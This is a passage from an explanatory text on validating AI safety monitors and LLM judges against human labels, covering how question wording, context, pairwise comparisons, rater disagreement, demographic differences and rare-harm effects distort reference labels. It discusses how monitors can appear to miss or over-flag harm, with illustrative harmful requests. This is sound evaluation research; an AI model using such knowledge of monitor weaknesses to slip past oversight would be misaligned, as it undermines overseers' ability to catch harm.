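A rater's label is her answer to the question the tester asked. If the monitor answers a different question, the two can disagree without either being wrong, so a label can be useless for testing the monitor even when the rater fully understood the item. Questions that look logically equivalent can still produce different labels.

### Spotting features and judging violations

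In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people apply a rule in the way its wording implies. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned anything with at least one of three features. For instance, the pet code banned dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking, and the forum guidelines banned comments that are threatening, obscene or negative about characteristics such as race or religion.

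For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each version of the task. One group never saw the code and only marked which of the three features were present. The researchers counted a violation if a person marked any of them. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Since each code depends only on its three features, both methods should find the same violations.

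For an average item, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two groups by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. In all four settings, the answers of people who only marked features amounted to a violation more often. The two groups' labels differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments.

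Comments are the closest of the four to content moderation. The 3.5% figure is weak evidence that the question changed the label of any particular comment, because up to 5% of items could show a difference by chance at the researchers' significance threshold. With 20 people per group, the test would also usually miss a difference of less than about 30 points on an item that divides opinion. The better evidence for comments is that people found slightly fewer violations on average, by less than 8 points, when they judged the rule itself. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so ordinary traffic, which has many clear cases, would probably show smaller differences.

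Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the people who read the code judged differently because they knew more about the situation. For example, an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. The researchers had another group mark features after reading what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" or whether a comment was "respectful". This group's labels still differed significantly from the direct verdicts in all four settings, so missing information about the situation can't explain the gap. The added context had no significant effect on how people marked features for meals and pets, but for comments it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. This group still didn't see the rule or learn that their answers would decide a violation, so the control does not rule out every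 effect of context.

Carelessness could explain part of the difference. Someone who wrongly marks each of three absent features 5% of the time will mark at least one in 14% of harmless items. However, people also marked 11 of the 12 features more often when they were not judging a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before.

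The gap also affects monitors. Classifiers trained on the feature labels raised more false alarms when the researchers scored them against direct verdicts, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. If a tester instead validated a monitor against reference labels built from a checklist, the monitor would seem to miss violations even if it matched people's direct verdicts.

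Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as correct because the aim is to automate human judgment. An operator who wants a rule enforced literally could reasonably prefer the checklist. On a question of fact, such as whether an agent deleted a file, raters who give the benefit of the doubt just miss more cases.

### Raters' own views or a written rule

Röttger and colleagues call annotation "descriptive" if it invites raters' own views and "prescriptive" if it enforces one written standard. Balagopalan and colleagues instead use "descriptive" for labels that record features, and they would apply the term to both methods.

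Descriptive annotation suits a monitor that predicts how people will react, such as a filter that hides comments a reader would find hurtful. The tester should then compare the monitor's output with the full distribution of raters' answers, because a majority vote discards the answers of a minority who took offence. Prescriptive annotation suits a monitor that enforces a content policy or a ban on certain agent actions. It takes more work, since someone has to write the rules and train raters to use them. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, were 300 pages long. Even long guidelines leave gaps that raters fill with their own opinions, but anyone can read the standard and object to it.

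Many datasets' creators never chose between capturing the range of raters' opinions and applying one view consistently. Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting labels do neither. Adding a short definition does not solve this. In their hate speech experiment, raters given only a definition disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their personal views.

The order and layout of questions on a form can also change the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first, in 39.3% when it came second and in 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. A monitor that flagged 43% of the tweets would look too lenient against the first set of labels and too strict against the other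 two.

### How much of the conversation raters see

Someone who reads only "Keep the hell out" will probably call it toxic, but the judgment changes if they see that the previous post asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a test with 10,000 comments from news sites. Raters saw each comment with the one before it, and the researchers compared their answers with the original labels from people who had seen the comment alone. The share of raters who found a comment toxic was unchanged for 66.1% of comments, lower for 24.3% and higher for 9.6%. When the researchers reduced the labels to yes or no, 94.7% stayed the same.

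That figure offers limited reassurance, because most comments are harmless with or without context. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports that raters who saw the previous comment called 1.2% of the replies in this dataset toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. (The two papers count toxic comments slightly differently, so their figures don't match exactly.) A monitor that reproduced the in-context labels perfectly could agree with the original labels on as many as 94% of replies, yet it would flag at most 17% of the replies that the original raters called toxic. Some of the drop in toxic labels may be due to the raters rather than the context, because Xenos and colleagues chose workers with a record of high accuracy.

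Context can make raters stricter as well as more lenient. In a smaller test with 250 Wikipedia comments, *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that seeing the context changed nine labels to toxic and four to non-toxic. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found that context changed the pooled label of 12% of tweets, and attributed some of these changes to raters apparently misled by the tone of the conversation.

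Fast-moving chat, where most messages are under four words long, is much harder to judge without context. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat*, had three raters identify which rule had been broken by each of 4,583 messages that moderators had acted against on the streaming site Twitch. When raters saw only the message, the pooled label was "no identifiable violation" for 32.9% of messages. This fell to 8.5% when they also saw the previous two minutes of chat, and to 7.5% when they saw the video as well. The number of messages labelled as breaking a rule against mentioning other streamers rose from 32 to 476 once raters saw the chat. Because the raters knew that a moderator had objected to every message, the study can't show how often context would lead raters to decide that a message broke no rule.

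People and a monitor may use the same context differently. Yue measured how much more often replies were labeled toxic when the previous comment was toxic. This ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when human raters could see the previous comment, but it fell for all seven language models when they could see it.

### Grades and comparisons

Testers can have raters grade each item separately or say which of two items is worse. Comparisons are easier. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, show how much easier with a formula from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Suppose an observer's impressions of risk follow a bell curve for safe items and another, equally wide, for unsafe ones. If d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then:

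accuracy when choosing the riskier of two items = Φ(d′/√2)

best accuracy when labelling one item = Φ(d′/2)

With a d′ of 1.5, the observer picks the riskier of two items 86% of the time but labels only 77% of single items correctly, even with the best possible cut-off between safe and unsafe. A badly placed cut-off lowers single-item accuracy below 77%. On one test with photographs of safe and dangerous scenes, the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave the dangerous scene a higher risk score in 86% of comparisons but labelled only 70% of scenes correctly.

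A monitor has to judge items one at a time, so a tester who validates it on pairs will overestimate its accuracy and learn nothing about its cut-off. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted items into five levels of risk and had people compare 1,000 pairs from different levels. People put 71.0% of the pairs in the intended order, called 18.2% a tie and reversed the rest. These results support the order of the levels but can't show at which level a monitor should start blocking.

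Scoring items separately and comparing them directly can even produce different winners. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score chatbot replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, pick the better of two replies or call them equal. The scores and choices agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most of the mismatches were ties under one method but not the other, but in 14.2% of pairs the two methods gave opposite winners, about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters, because even with the same method one rater's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time.

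Raters often agree more on comparisons than on ratings, as five experts did when judging paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). But raters can agree on which item is better even when neither is safe. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 clinicians compared medical answers from language models and also scored them for harmlessness. The model they preferred most often, GPT-OSS-120B, got a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3, which came second to last in preference.

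The models did not all answer the same questions, so these rates can't be used to rank them by safety. Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, preference and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated (their rank correlation works out to about zero, although one of the figures gives −0.64). This is partly because the clinicians answered one question about which answer was better and another about whether each was safe. OpenAI's reviewers for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also saw replies side by side, but gave each one its own safety score from 0 to 3 and ranked the replies for helpfulness separately.

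### One reply, several labels

The question "Is this harmful?" doesn't specify what the rater should judge. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each labeled by 123 people who were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers fitted a short list of readable rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people had marked safe replies as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, apparently because they were judging the whole conversation. Others marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

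Suppose a user complains about the immigrants on his street and asks a chatbot how to frighten one family into leaving. The chatbot replies, "That sounds stressful. How long have you lived there?" It hasn't helped with the threat, but it hasn't objected either.

| Question for the rater | Label |
|---|---|
| Does the user want something harmful? | Harmful |
| Is this conversation unsafe? | Harmful |
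| Did the chatbot do what the user asked? | Harmless |
| Would the reply help anyone cause harm? | Harmless |
| Did the chatbot respond properly to a threat? | Depends on the policy |

Suppose a test contains 1,000 conversations, and in 400 of them the user asks for something harmful. The chatbot helps in 100 of these and refuses or deflects in the other 300. The monitor is meant to flag replies that would help someone cause harm, and it flags exactly those 100. If the raters judge whole conversations, they label all 400 harmful. The monitor's apparent sensitivity is then 25%, and it agrees with the raters on 70% of items, although it has made no mistakes. A cruder monitor that flagged every harmful request would score 100% on both measures while wrongly flagging 300 safe replies.

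A minority of confused raters is enough to distort the results. If a third of raters judge the whole conversation, and the tester takes the majority verdict of three raters drawn at random, about 26% of the 300 safe replies will get the wrong label. The faultless monitor would then appear to have a sensitivity of 56%.

Labels for intent, compliance and likely harm can also differ in other ways. Barrios and Barrios describe a user who asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains and includes a picture that shows he is on the track. Two models recommended shutter speeds without mentioning the danger. The user means no harm and the text of the answers is innocuous, so only a rater who sees the picture and considers what might happen next would object. Conversely, a chatbot can comply with a request for dangerous instructions but produce something that would never work. Raters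 in the large audit of LLM judges described earlier still had to count such answers as harmful.

LLM judges are sensitive to wording as well. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by safety under 12 versions of a judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped. When a monitor and its raters disagree, the cause may therefore be the wording of the question given to either.

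### Matching the rater's question to the monitor's

A tester can avoid most of these mismatches if, before drafting anything for raters, they write down what the monitor has to decide. The description should state whether the monitor judges the request, the reply or the whole exchange, and whether it looks for bad intent, compliance or likely harm. It should also settle known borderline cases, such as replies that change the subject. Wang and colleagues label the image, the request and the reply separately, so a safe reply to a dangerous request need not be labeled harmful.

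*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) comes close to a matched design. Three trained annotators saw the prompt, the full dialogue, the reply and the written specification for the relevant type of harm. They judged prompts and replies in separate tasks. The LLM judge used a more detailed list of yes-or-no questions written for each prompt, so it could still disagree with the annotators if that list and the specification differed.

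If the monitor enforces a rule, raters should read the rule and say whether the item breaks it. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting a test set of such direct verdicts for the setting where the system will operate. Raters can also record which clause they applied, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes. The tester can then see whether two raters who disagree read the rule differently or noticed different things in the item.

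How much context raters should see depends on the purpose of the test. If they see exactly what the monitor sees, the score reflects how well the monitor interprets its input. If they see more, the score also counts harm that the monitor had no way of detecting. An operator needs this second score to know how much harm gets through, but a low score may mean that the monitor lacks information rather than that it interprets its input badly. Labelling a few hundred items both ways would show how much of the problem is missing information.

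Before paying for thousands of labels, a tester can have two groups of raters label the same hundred items, giving each group one of two wordings that seem equivalent. The sample should include some safe refusals of harmful requests, because these show whether raters are judging the user instead of the reply.

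## Items on which people disagree

People can give different answers to the same question about the same item. When five raters split three to two, the majority's answer usually becomes the gold label, and a monitor that gives the other answer is marked wrong. Whether that is fair depends on why the two raters disagreed with the majority.

Raters can disagree because of inattention, an unclear item or rule, or a difference in values. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how long a person can go without eating, and the chatbot answers with a few plain facts. One rater clicks "harmless" because she stopped reading halfway. Another can't tell whether the teenager is preparing for a religious fast or has an eating disorder, or whether a rule against "promoting disordered eating" covers plain facts. A third understands the conversation and the rule, but thinks teenagers deserve straight answers.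 *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* divides unclear tasks into ambiguous ones, which lack the context needed to work out what a speaker meant, and vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

Pooling labels should remove only the disagreement caused by inattention, and a majority vote helps with that only if raters make mistakes on different items (discussed in the section on distorted images). When the item or rule is unclear, adding raters only gives a more precise measure of how people guess at its meaning. When values differ, a majority vote can be unstable as well as unfair to the minority. If 55% of a population finds an item harmful, a random panel of five will label it harmful 59% of the time, and two such panels will disagree 48% of the time. A panel of thousands would almost always label it harmful, but the other 45% would not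 have made a mistake.

It is hard to tell from labels alone whether a disagreement reflects sincere belief or rater error. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports recruiting 123 people to judge the safety of chatbot conversations and removing 19 of them for poor work. Some had rushed, and others had given every conversation the same label. A rater who sincerely found all the conversations acceptable would also have given them the same label. The paper acknowledges that separating sincere beliefs from error needs more work.

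### When either answer seems reasonable

Disagreement can also exist inside one person's head. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a rater may find several answers reasonable but have to choose one. They call the answers a rater would accept her response set. In a yes-or-no safety test there are three possible sets: only "harmful", only "harmless", or both. The researchers then break the observed labels down into three parts:

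O = F × E × θ*

Here θ* is the share of raters who would report each response set if they made no mistakes. E contains the error rates, the chances that a rater with one response set reports another by mistake. F contains the chances that a rater with a given response set picks each option when she may pick only one. O is the share of raters who choose each of "harmful" and "harmless", which is all an ordinary test records.

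Suppose 30% of raters think only "harmful" fits an item, 30% think only "harmless" fits, and 40% would accept either. If the raters who accept either pick "harmless" 90% of the time, 34% of all raters say "harmful" and the gold label is "harmless". If they pick "harmful" 90% of the time, 66% say "harmful" and the gold label becomes "harmful", although nobody's belief about the item has changed. An instruction such as "when in doubt, flag it" could cause such a shift, and so could a reluctance to accuse, which Balagopalan and colleagues suspect affects people who judge violations.

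Rater errors also change the figures. If one in five of the raters who think only "harmful" fits misread the item and answer as if only "harmless" fit, the 34% becomes 28%. More careful raters would fix that but would not affect the 32-point swing caused by undecided raters.

A tester can't infer from forced-choice labels which answers raters consider reasonable. If 34% of raters say "harmful", the share who would accept that label could range from 34%, if nobody finds both answers reasonable, to 100%, if everybody does. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets (the answers each rater would accept) can be inferred from forced choices only when the task is "fully specified". In a yes-or-no task, that means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

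Losing this information can lead a tester to choose the wrong judge. The table below uses the people from the example, and those who are undecided lean towards "harmless". Judge A has the same response sets as the people but leans towards "harmful" when forced to choose. Judge B is never undecided. The judges' percentages are shares of repeated runs on the same item.

| | Only "harmful" | Only "harmless" | Either | Choose "harmful" when forced | Would accept "harmful" |
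|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 34% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Judge B | 34% | 66% | 0% | 34% | 34% |

On forced choices, judge B matches people perfectly and judge A gets the item wrong. But suppose an operator wants to block anything that at least half of people would accept calling harmful. People's response sets then imply that the operator should block the item, which judge A would do and judge B would not.

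Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks. They ran eight commercial models as judges, ten times per item, with both forced-choice and response-set instructions. In one task, identifying toxic online comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge by ordinary forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small was seventh of eight. The researchers also used response sets to determine which comments each judge and the human raters would allow or suppress. When they compared those decisions, Mistral Small came first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 30% worse. In the published version, which covers nine models, the largest such shortfall across the tasks was 31%.

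The human half of this comparison is partly assumed. The datasets contain only forced choices from people, so nobody knows how many raters would have accepted both answers. The researchers tried a range of values for a quantity they call β. In a toxicity or safety test, β is the share of the raters who chose the harmless label who would also have accepted the harmful one:

share who would accept "harmful" = share who chose "harmful" + β × share who chose "harmless"

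In the worked example, β is about 55% when the undecided lean towards "harmless" and 12% when they lean towards "harmful", but the formula gives 70% both times. The researchers took the range they tried for people from the judges, whose β they could measure. The judges' β varied a lot, for instance from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model when judging the fluency of summaries.

The experiment therefore shows how badly ordinary validation can go wrong, but not how often it does. On average across the tasks, the best forced-choice measure picked judges almost as good as those picked by the response-set measure until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. This forced-choice measure is a form of KL divergence, which compares the full distribution of human answers with the judge's. Agreement with the majority label did noticeably worse, even at low β.

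A team that already has thousands of forced-choice labels does not need to start again. In the simulations, 100 pairs of ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to estimate how raters choose when unsure (β), and the judge selected using that estimate was nearly as good as the one selected using full response sets. This assumes that unsure raters choose the same way on every item in a task. If they lean towards "harmful" when a child is involved and towards "harmless" when the item is a joke, as they may, a single β would be wrong for both.

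### Comparing a judge with one person

When people disagree, no automated judge can match all of them, so testers often ask whether it does as well as a person would. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of conversations about mental health, compared an automated safety judge with 488 ratings by 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49, and the study concludes that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. That conclusion depends on how closely clinicians' ratings correlate with one another. A result of 0.49 would be poor if the correlation between clinicians were 0.8, and good if it were 0.4.

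*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the figure for human agreement can come out too low when it is used as a baseline for a judge. Evaluators usually compare the judge with the panel's pooled rating but compare people with one another individually. Suppose each person's rating is the item's real severity plus an independent error, and that the errors vary as much as the severities do. Two people's ratings will then correlate at 0.50, but one person's rating will correlate at about 0.65 with the average of five others, because averaging cancels much of the error. A judge exactly as error-prone as a person would also correlate at about 0.65 with the panel's average, and would seem more accurate than a person if compared with the 0.50 figure.

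For a fair comparison, He and colleagues hold out each rater in turn and measure how well that person agrees with the median of the rest. They also group the items by how much people agreed on them and repeat the comparison within each group. One of their datasets contains 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six volunteers rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the 200 most contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.63, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, while the volunteers' agreement with each other was 0.40. But a held-out volunteer's agreement with the median of the others was 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 could be chance. GPT-4's agreement with individual volunteers was still slightly higher, by 0.07, than the volunteers' agreement with each other.

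Even a held-out person is at a disadvantage on contested items, because that person's own rating helped to make the item contested. For example, if two raters give yes-or-no labels and an item counts as contested when they disagree, their agreement on contested items is zero by definition. A coin flip would agree with either rater half the time, so it would appear to outperform both.

He and colleagues found this effect in ratings of code summaries, which describe in words what a piece of code does. When all three raters gave a summary different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than a held-out rater, leading by 0.43 for both Java and Python code. The researchers then treated one rater as the judge and used only the other two to decide which summaries were contested. That rater appeared to outperform people by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only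 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's lead on contested summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than people do.

The opposite happens on items where everyone agreed. A held-out rater's agreement there is always 1.00, because any dissent would have put the item in another group. When only the other five volunteers' ratings determined which commit messages counted as unanimous, the held-out person's agreement fell to 0.93 on how well messages described the change and 0.76 on how well they explained the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. Sorting items by agreement without such a check makes judges look too weak on clear items and too strong on contested ones.

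Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, though two of the gaps could be due to chance. Three later models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better. On code readability, however, a method that has several AI agents negotiate a score reached 0.52, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person.

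#### What carries over to safety

These scores come from small panels who rated summaries, commit messages and code, so a safety team can't use them to judge how its own monitor compares with people. The two distortions also apply to monitors, because they result from how testers set up the comparison, not from what the items are about.

With yes-or-no safety labels, a tester could have six people label each item, hold out one at a time, and score both that person and the monitor against the majority of the other five, who can't tie. To report results on contested items separately, the tester could split the six into two groups of three. Items the first group disagreed on would count as contested, and the second group would supply the labels and the held-out person. He and colleagues used this design as a check on the commit messages, and GPT-4's lead on the contested ones shrank to 0.03.

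Their proposal for a single summary score is harder to transfer. Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA, is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to each other:

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

For each item, C is the average distance between two people's ratings, and D is the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's. R is the average distance between people's ratings and those of a random scorer that uses each score as often as people do. The item's weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, so contested items count for less. On a five-point scale where people use each score equally often, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero.

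With yes-or-no labels from three raters, the formula discards every item on which they split, because the average distance between the raters is then 2/3 and the random scorer's distance can't be greater than that. A safety team with three raters per item would score its monitor only on the unanimous cases, where the team is least likely to learn about borderline behaviour.

A matched human baseline doesn't correct for mistakes that people share. On a question of fact, a monitor that is always right can still score below a held-out person who makes the same mistakes as the labelers.

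### Differences between groups of raters

If groups of people differ systematically, the gold label depends on whom the tester recruits. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of everyone else find an item harmful. If the group supplies a fifth of the raters, 48% of the panel will say "harmful" and the gold label will be "harmless". If it supplies half, 60% will say "harmful" and that will be the label. Inattention and random differences in taste, by contrast, would affect every panel in roughly the same way.

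Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset to study such differences in conversational safety. Its more balanced part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After some raters were removed, 104 raters from the United States remained, and each judged every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and the researchers counted a single "yes" as "unsafe". By that rule, 33% of the verdicts were "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

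The paper compares how strongly raters agreed with others in their own racial or ethnic group. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but white raters agreed most by two other measures, one of which is the share of raters who gave their group's most popular answer. Even where agreement differed between groups, this doesn't establish that any group flags more conversations than another, since a group's members can agree closely on a lenient standard or a strict one. The groups were also small, with 13 to 25 people each. Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic characteristics influenced perceptions of safety more than others.

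Tests of image generators give more direct evidence that the choice of raters can change the verdict. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated the small panels that companies typically use. For each pair of a prompt and an image, the researchers drew five ratings at random from one demographic group and five from everyone else, averaged each set into a verdict of safe or unsafe, and repeated this 100 times. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 pairs for bias that the other panels marked safe. Panels from Generation Z also flagged more bias than panels of older raters. If a company had recruited five raters without regard to background, its gold label for these pairs would have depended on who happened to be recruited.

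Showing that groups of raters differ takes many raters per group and many items, as in the simulations. A single example can mislead. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image that a model generated for the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". Young Latinx and South Asian men rated it mostly not harmful, while young Black men and young Latinx women rated it completely harmful. But only 25 people rated the image, and the paper's categories of ethnicity, age and gender make about 30 groups, so each group is roughly one person. The example shows only that individuals disagree widely about gore.

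The results on images may not apply to conversations, where harm depends more on what someone might do with an answer. For a monitor that reviews agents' actions, demographic differences probably matter less than differences in expertise, though no study described here has tested this.

### One owner's verdict or the whole distribution

All 350 DICES conversations also have a label from a trust and safety expert, one of the in-house staff who write the rating guidelines. Five other experts checked each label. The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert said "unsafe" in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. A monitor that reproduced every expert label would match the crowd's majority label 66% of the time.

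The experts may have known the policy better and caught violations that the crowd missed, or they may have been stricter than the public. The majority rule may also have contributed, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters called unsafe would still get the crowd label "safe". Some raters may have been answering a different question, like those in the study by Oesterling and colleagues who judged the user instead of the chatbot.

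If the monitor enforces a written policy, there is a good case for letting the policy's owner decide disputed items. The owner can say what an unclear rule was supposed to mean, which outside raters cannot do, however many there are, and can rewrite the rule when the same doubt keeps coming up. Users and staff know whom to hold responsible, and the monitor's developers get one consistent target instead of a mixture of readings that nobody intended. Under this approach, the 30% of conversations that only the expert called unsafe count as mistakes by the crowd, unless the expert misapplied the policy.

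But the owner's verdict is one opinion about who gets hurt. An expert in a company's head office may not see why a joke offends the people it is about, or may not know the slang it uses. If the only record of a conversation is the label "safe", nobody can later find out that most raters from one group objected to it. Aroyo and colleagues therefore treat such differences between raters as diversity to record rather than as bias to remove by default.

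Keeping the full distribution of labels preserves those objections and lets different operators use the same data. A children's app might block anything that 10% of raters find harmful, while a forum for adults might require 60%. Guerdan and colleagues similarly argue that, with response sets, whoever uses the judge should decide what happens to items that are toxic on one reading and harmless on another. The policy owner still decides, but by setting a general threshold instead of ruling on each item.

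Estimating a distribution, however, takes many raters per item. If raters are evenly split on an item, the 95% margin of error for the share who object is about ±44 percentage points with five raters and ±10 with 104. Five labels are far too few to show whether a tenth or a third of people would object. A distribution also keeps careless answers along with sincere ones, so a tester who uses it needs some way other than a majority vote to remove inattentive raters.

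The distribution of human labels is a suitable standard for monitors that predict people's reactions, as the comparison of descriptive and prescriptive annotation showed. For a monitor that applies a policy, disagreement among raters is more useful as a warning. If the policy's owner calls an item a violation and 40% of trained raters disagree, the rule probably needs clearer wording, and the item is a poor test for ranking two monitors until the rule is clarified. If reviewers disagree on a question of fact, such as whether a login routine contains a secret password, the tester should ask those who say yes what they found.

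## Rare harms, item order and fatigue

An item's reference label can change even when the item, the question and the rater stay the same. Whether a rater calls a borderline message harmful depends partly on how many harmful messages she has just seen, whether anyone tells her when she is wrong, and how much she has already reviewed.

### Two reasons for missing harm

A rater may miss harm because she can't tell harmful items from harmless ones, or because she is reluctant to say "harmful". Signal detection theory, which came up earlier in the comparison of single labels with paired choices, separates these causes. Its d′ is the distance between the two bell curves of her impressions, one for harmless items and one for harmful ones. The criterion is the level of perceived risk above which she answers "harmful". Researchers calculate both from her hit rate, which is her sensitivity, and her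 false alarm rate, which is one minus her specificity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. When c is zero, the criterion lies midway between the two curves. Psychologists call a rater with a positive c conservative, because the rater leans towards "harmless", and a rater with a negative c liberal.

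A rater with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion flags 84% of harmful items and 16% of harmless ones. If she moves her criterion up by 0.75, she flags 60% of harmful items and 4% of harmless ones. She now misses more than twice as many harmful items, although she can tell the two kinds apart just as well as before.

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Correct labels if half the items are harmful | Correct labels if 2% are harmful |
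|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Conservative (c = 0.75) | 60% | 4% | 78% | 95% |

Someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore flag items less readily when harm is rare. That is a bad policy if a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, as it often is in safety work.

### Rare targets and widening categories

People become more conservative when the thing they are looking for is rare, so they miss more of it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

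Experts also miss more at work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. The radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in their daily work than they did in this session.

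*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations more conservative than when about half the trials had a target, with no reliable change in d′. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which may be overestimated because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

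Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to apply a category more broadly. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

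The category "blue" still widened when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students seems to have reduced the widening but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed. The effect also appeared in judgments closer to content moderation. As threatening faces became rare, students saw more threat in neutral faces, and as unethical research proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

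In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback largely determines which effect occurs. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it.

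The researchers attribute the difference to what people notice. Without feedback, a person may notice only that she is saying "blue" less often, and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, she learns that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she says it less. But people can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. The radiologists in the screening service presumably knew that few women have cancer, and a moderator who has been told that most posts are harmless could become more reluctant to flag posts.

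Whether a widened category is an error depends on what the label stands for. If the label records how members of a forum react to a post, it should change when the forum becomes more civil and members start to take offence at mild sarcasm. But if raters are applying a written policy that hasn't changed, and they would allow a post in January but forbid it in June, one of those labels is wrong.

### Skin lesions and blood cells

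Medical images provide a better test than coloured dots because they are complex and have a diagnosis. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people, from novices to doctors, used a commercial labelling app to classify photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. Each batch had 80 photographs, and either 50% or 20% of them showed melanoma. People either learned after each answer whether they were right or received no feedback.

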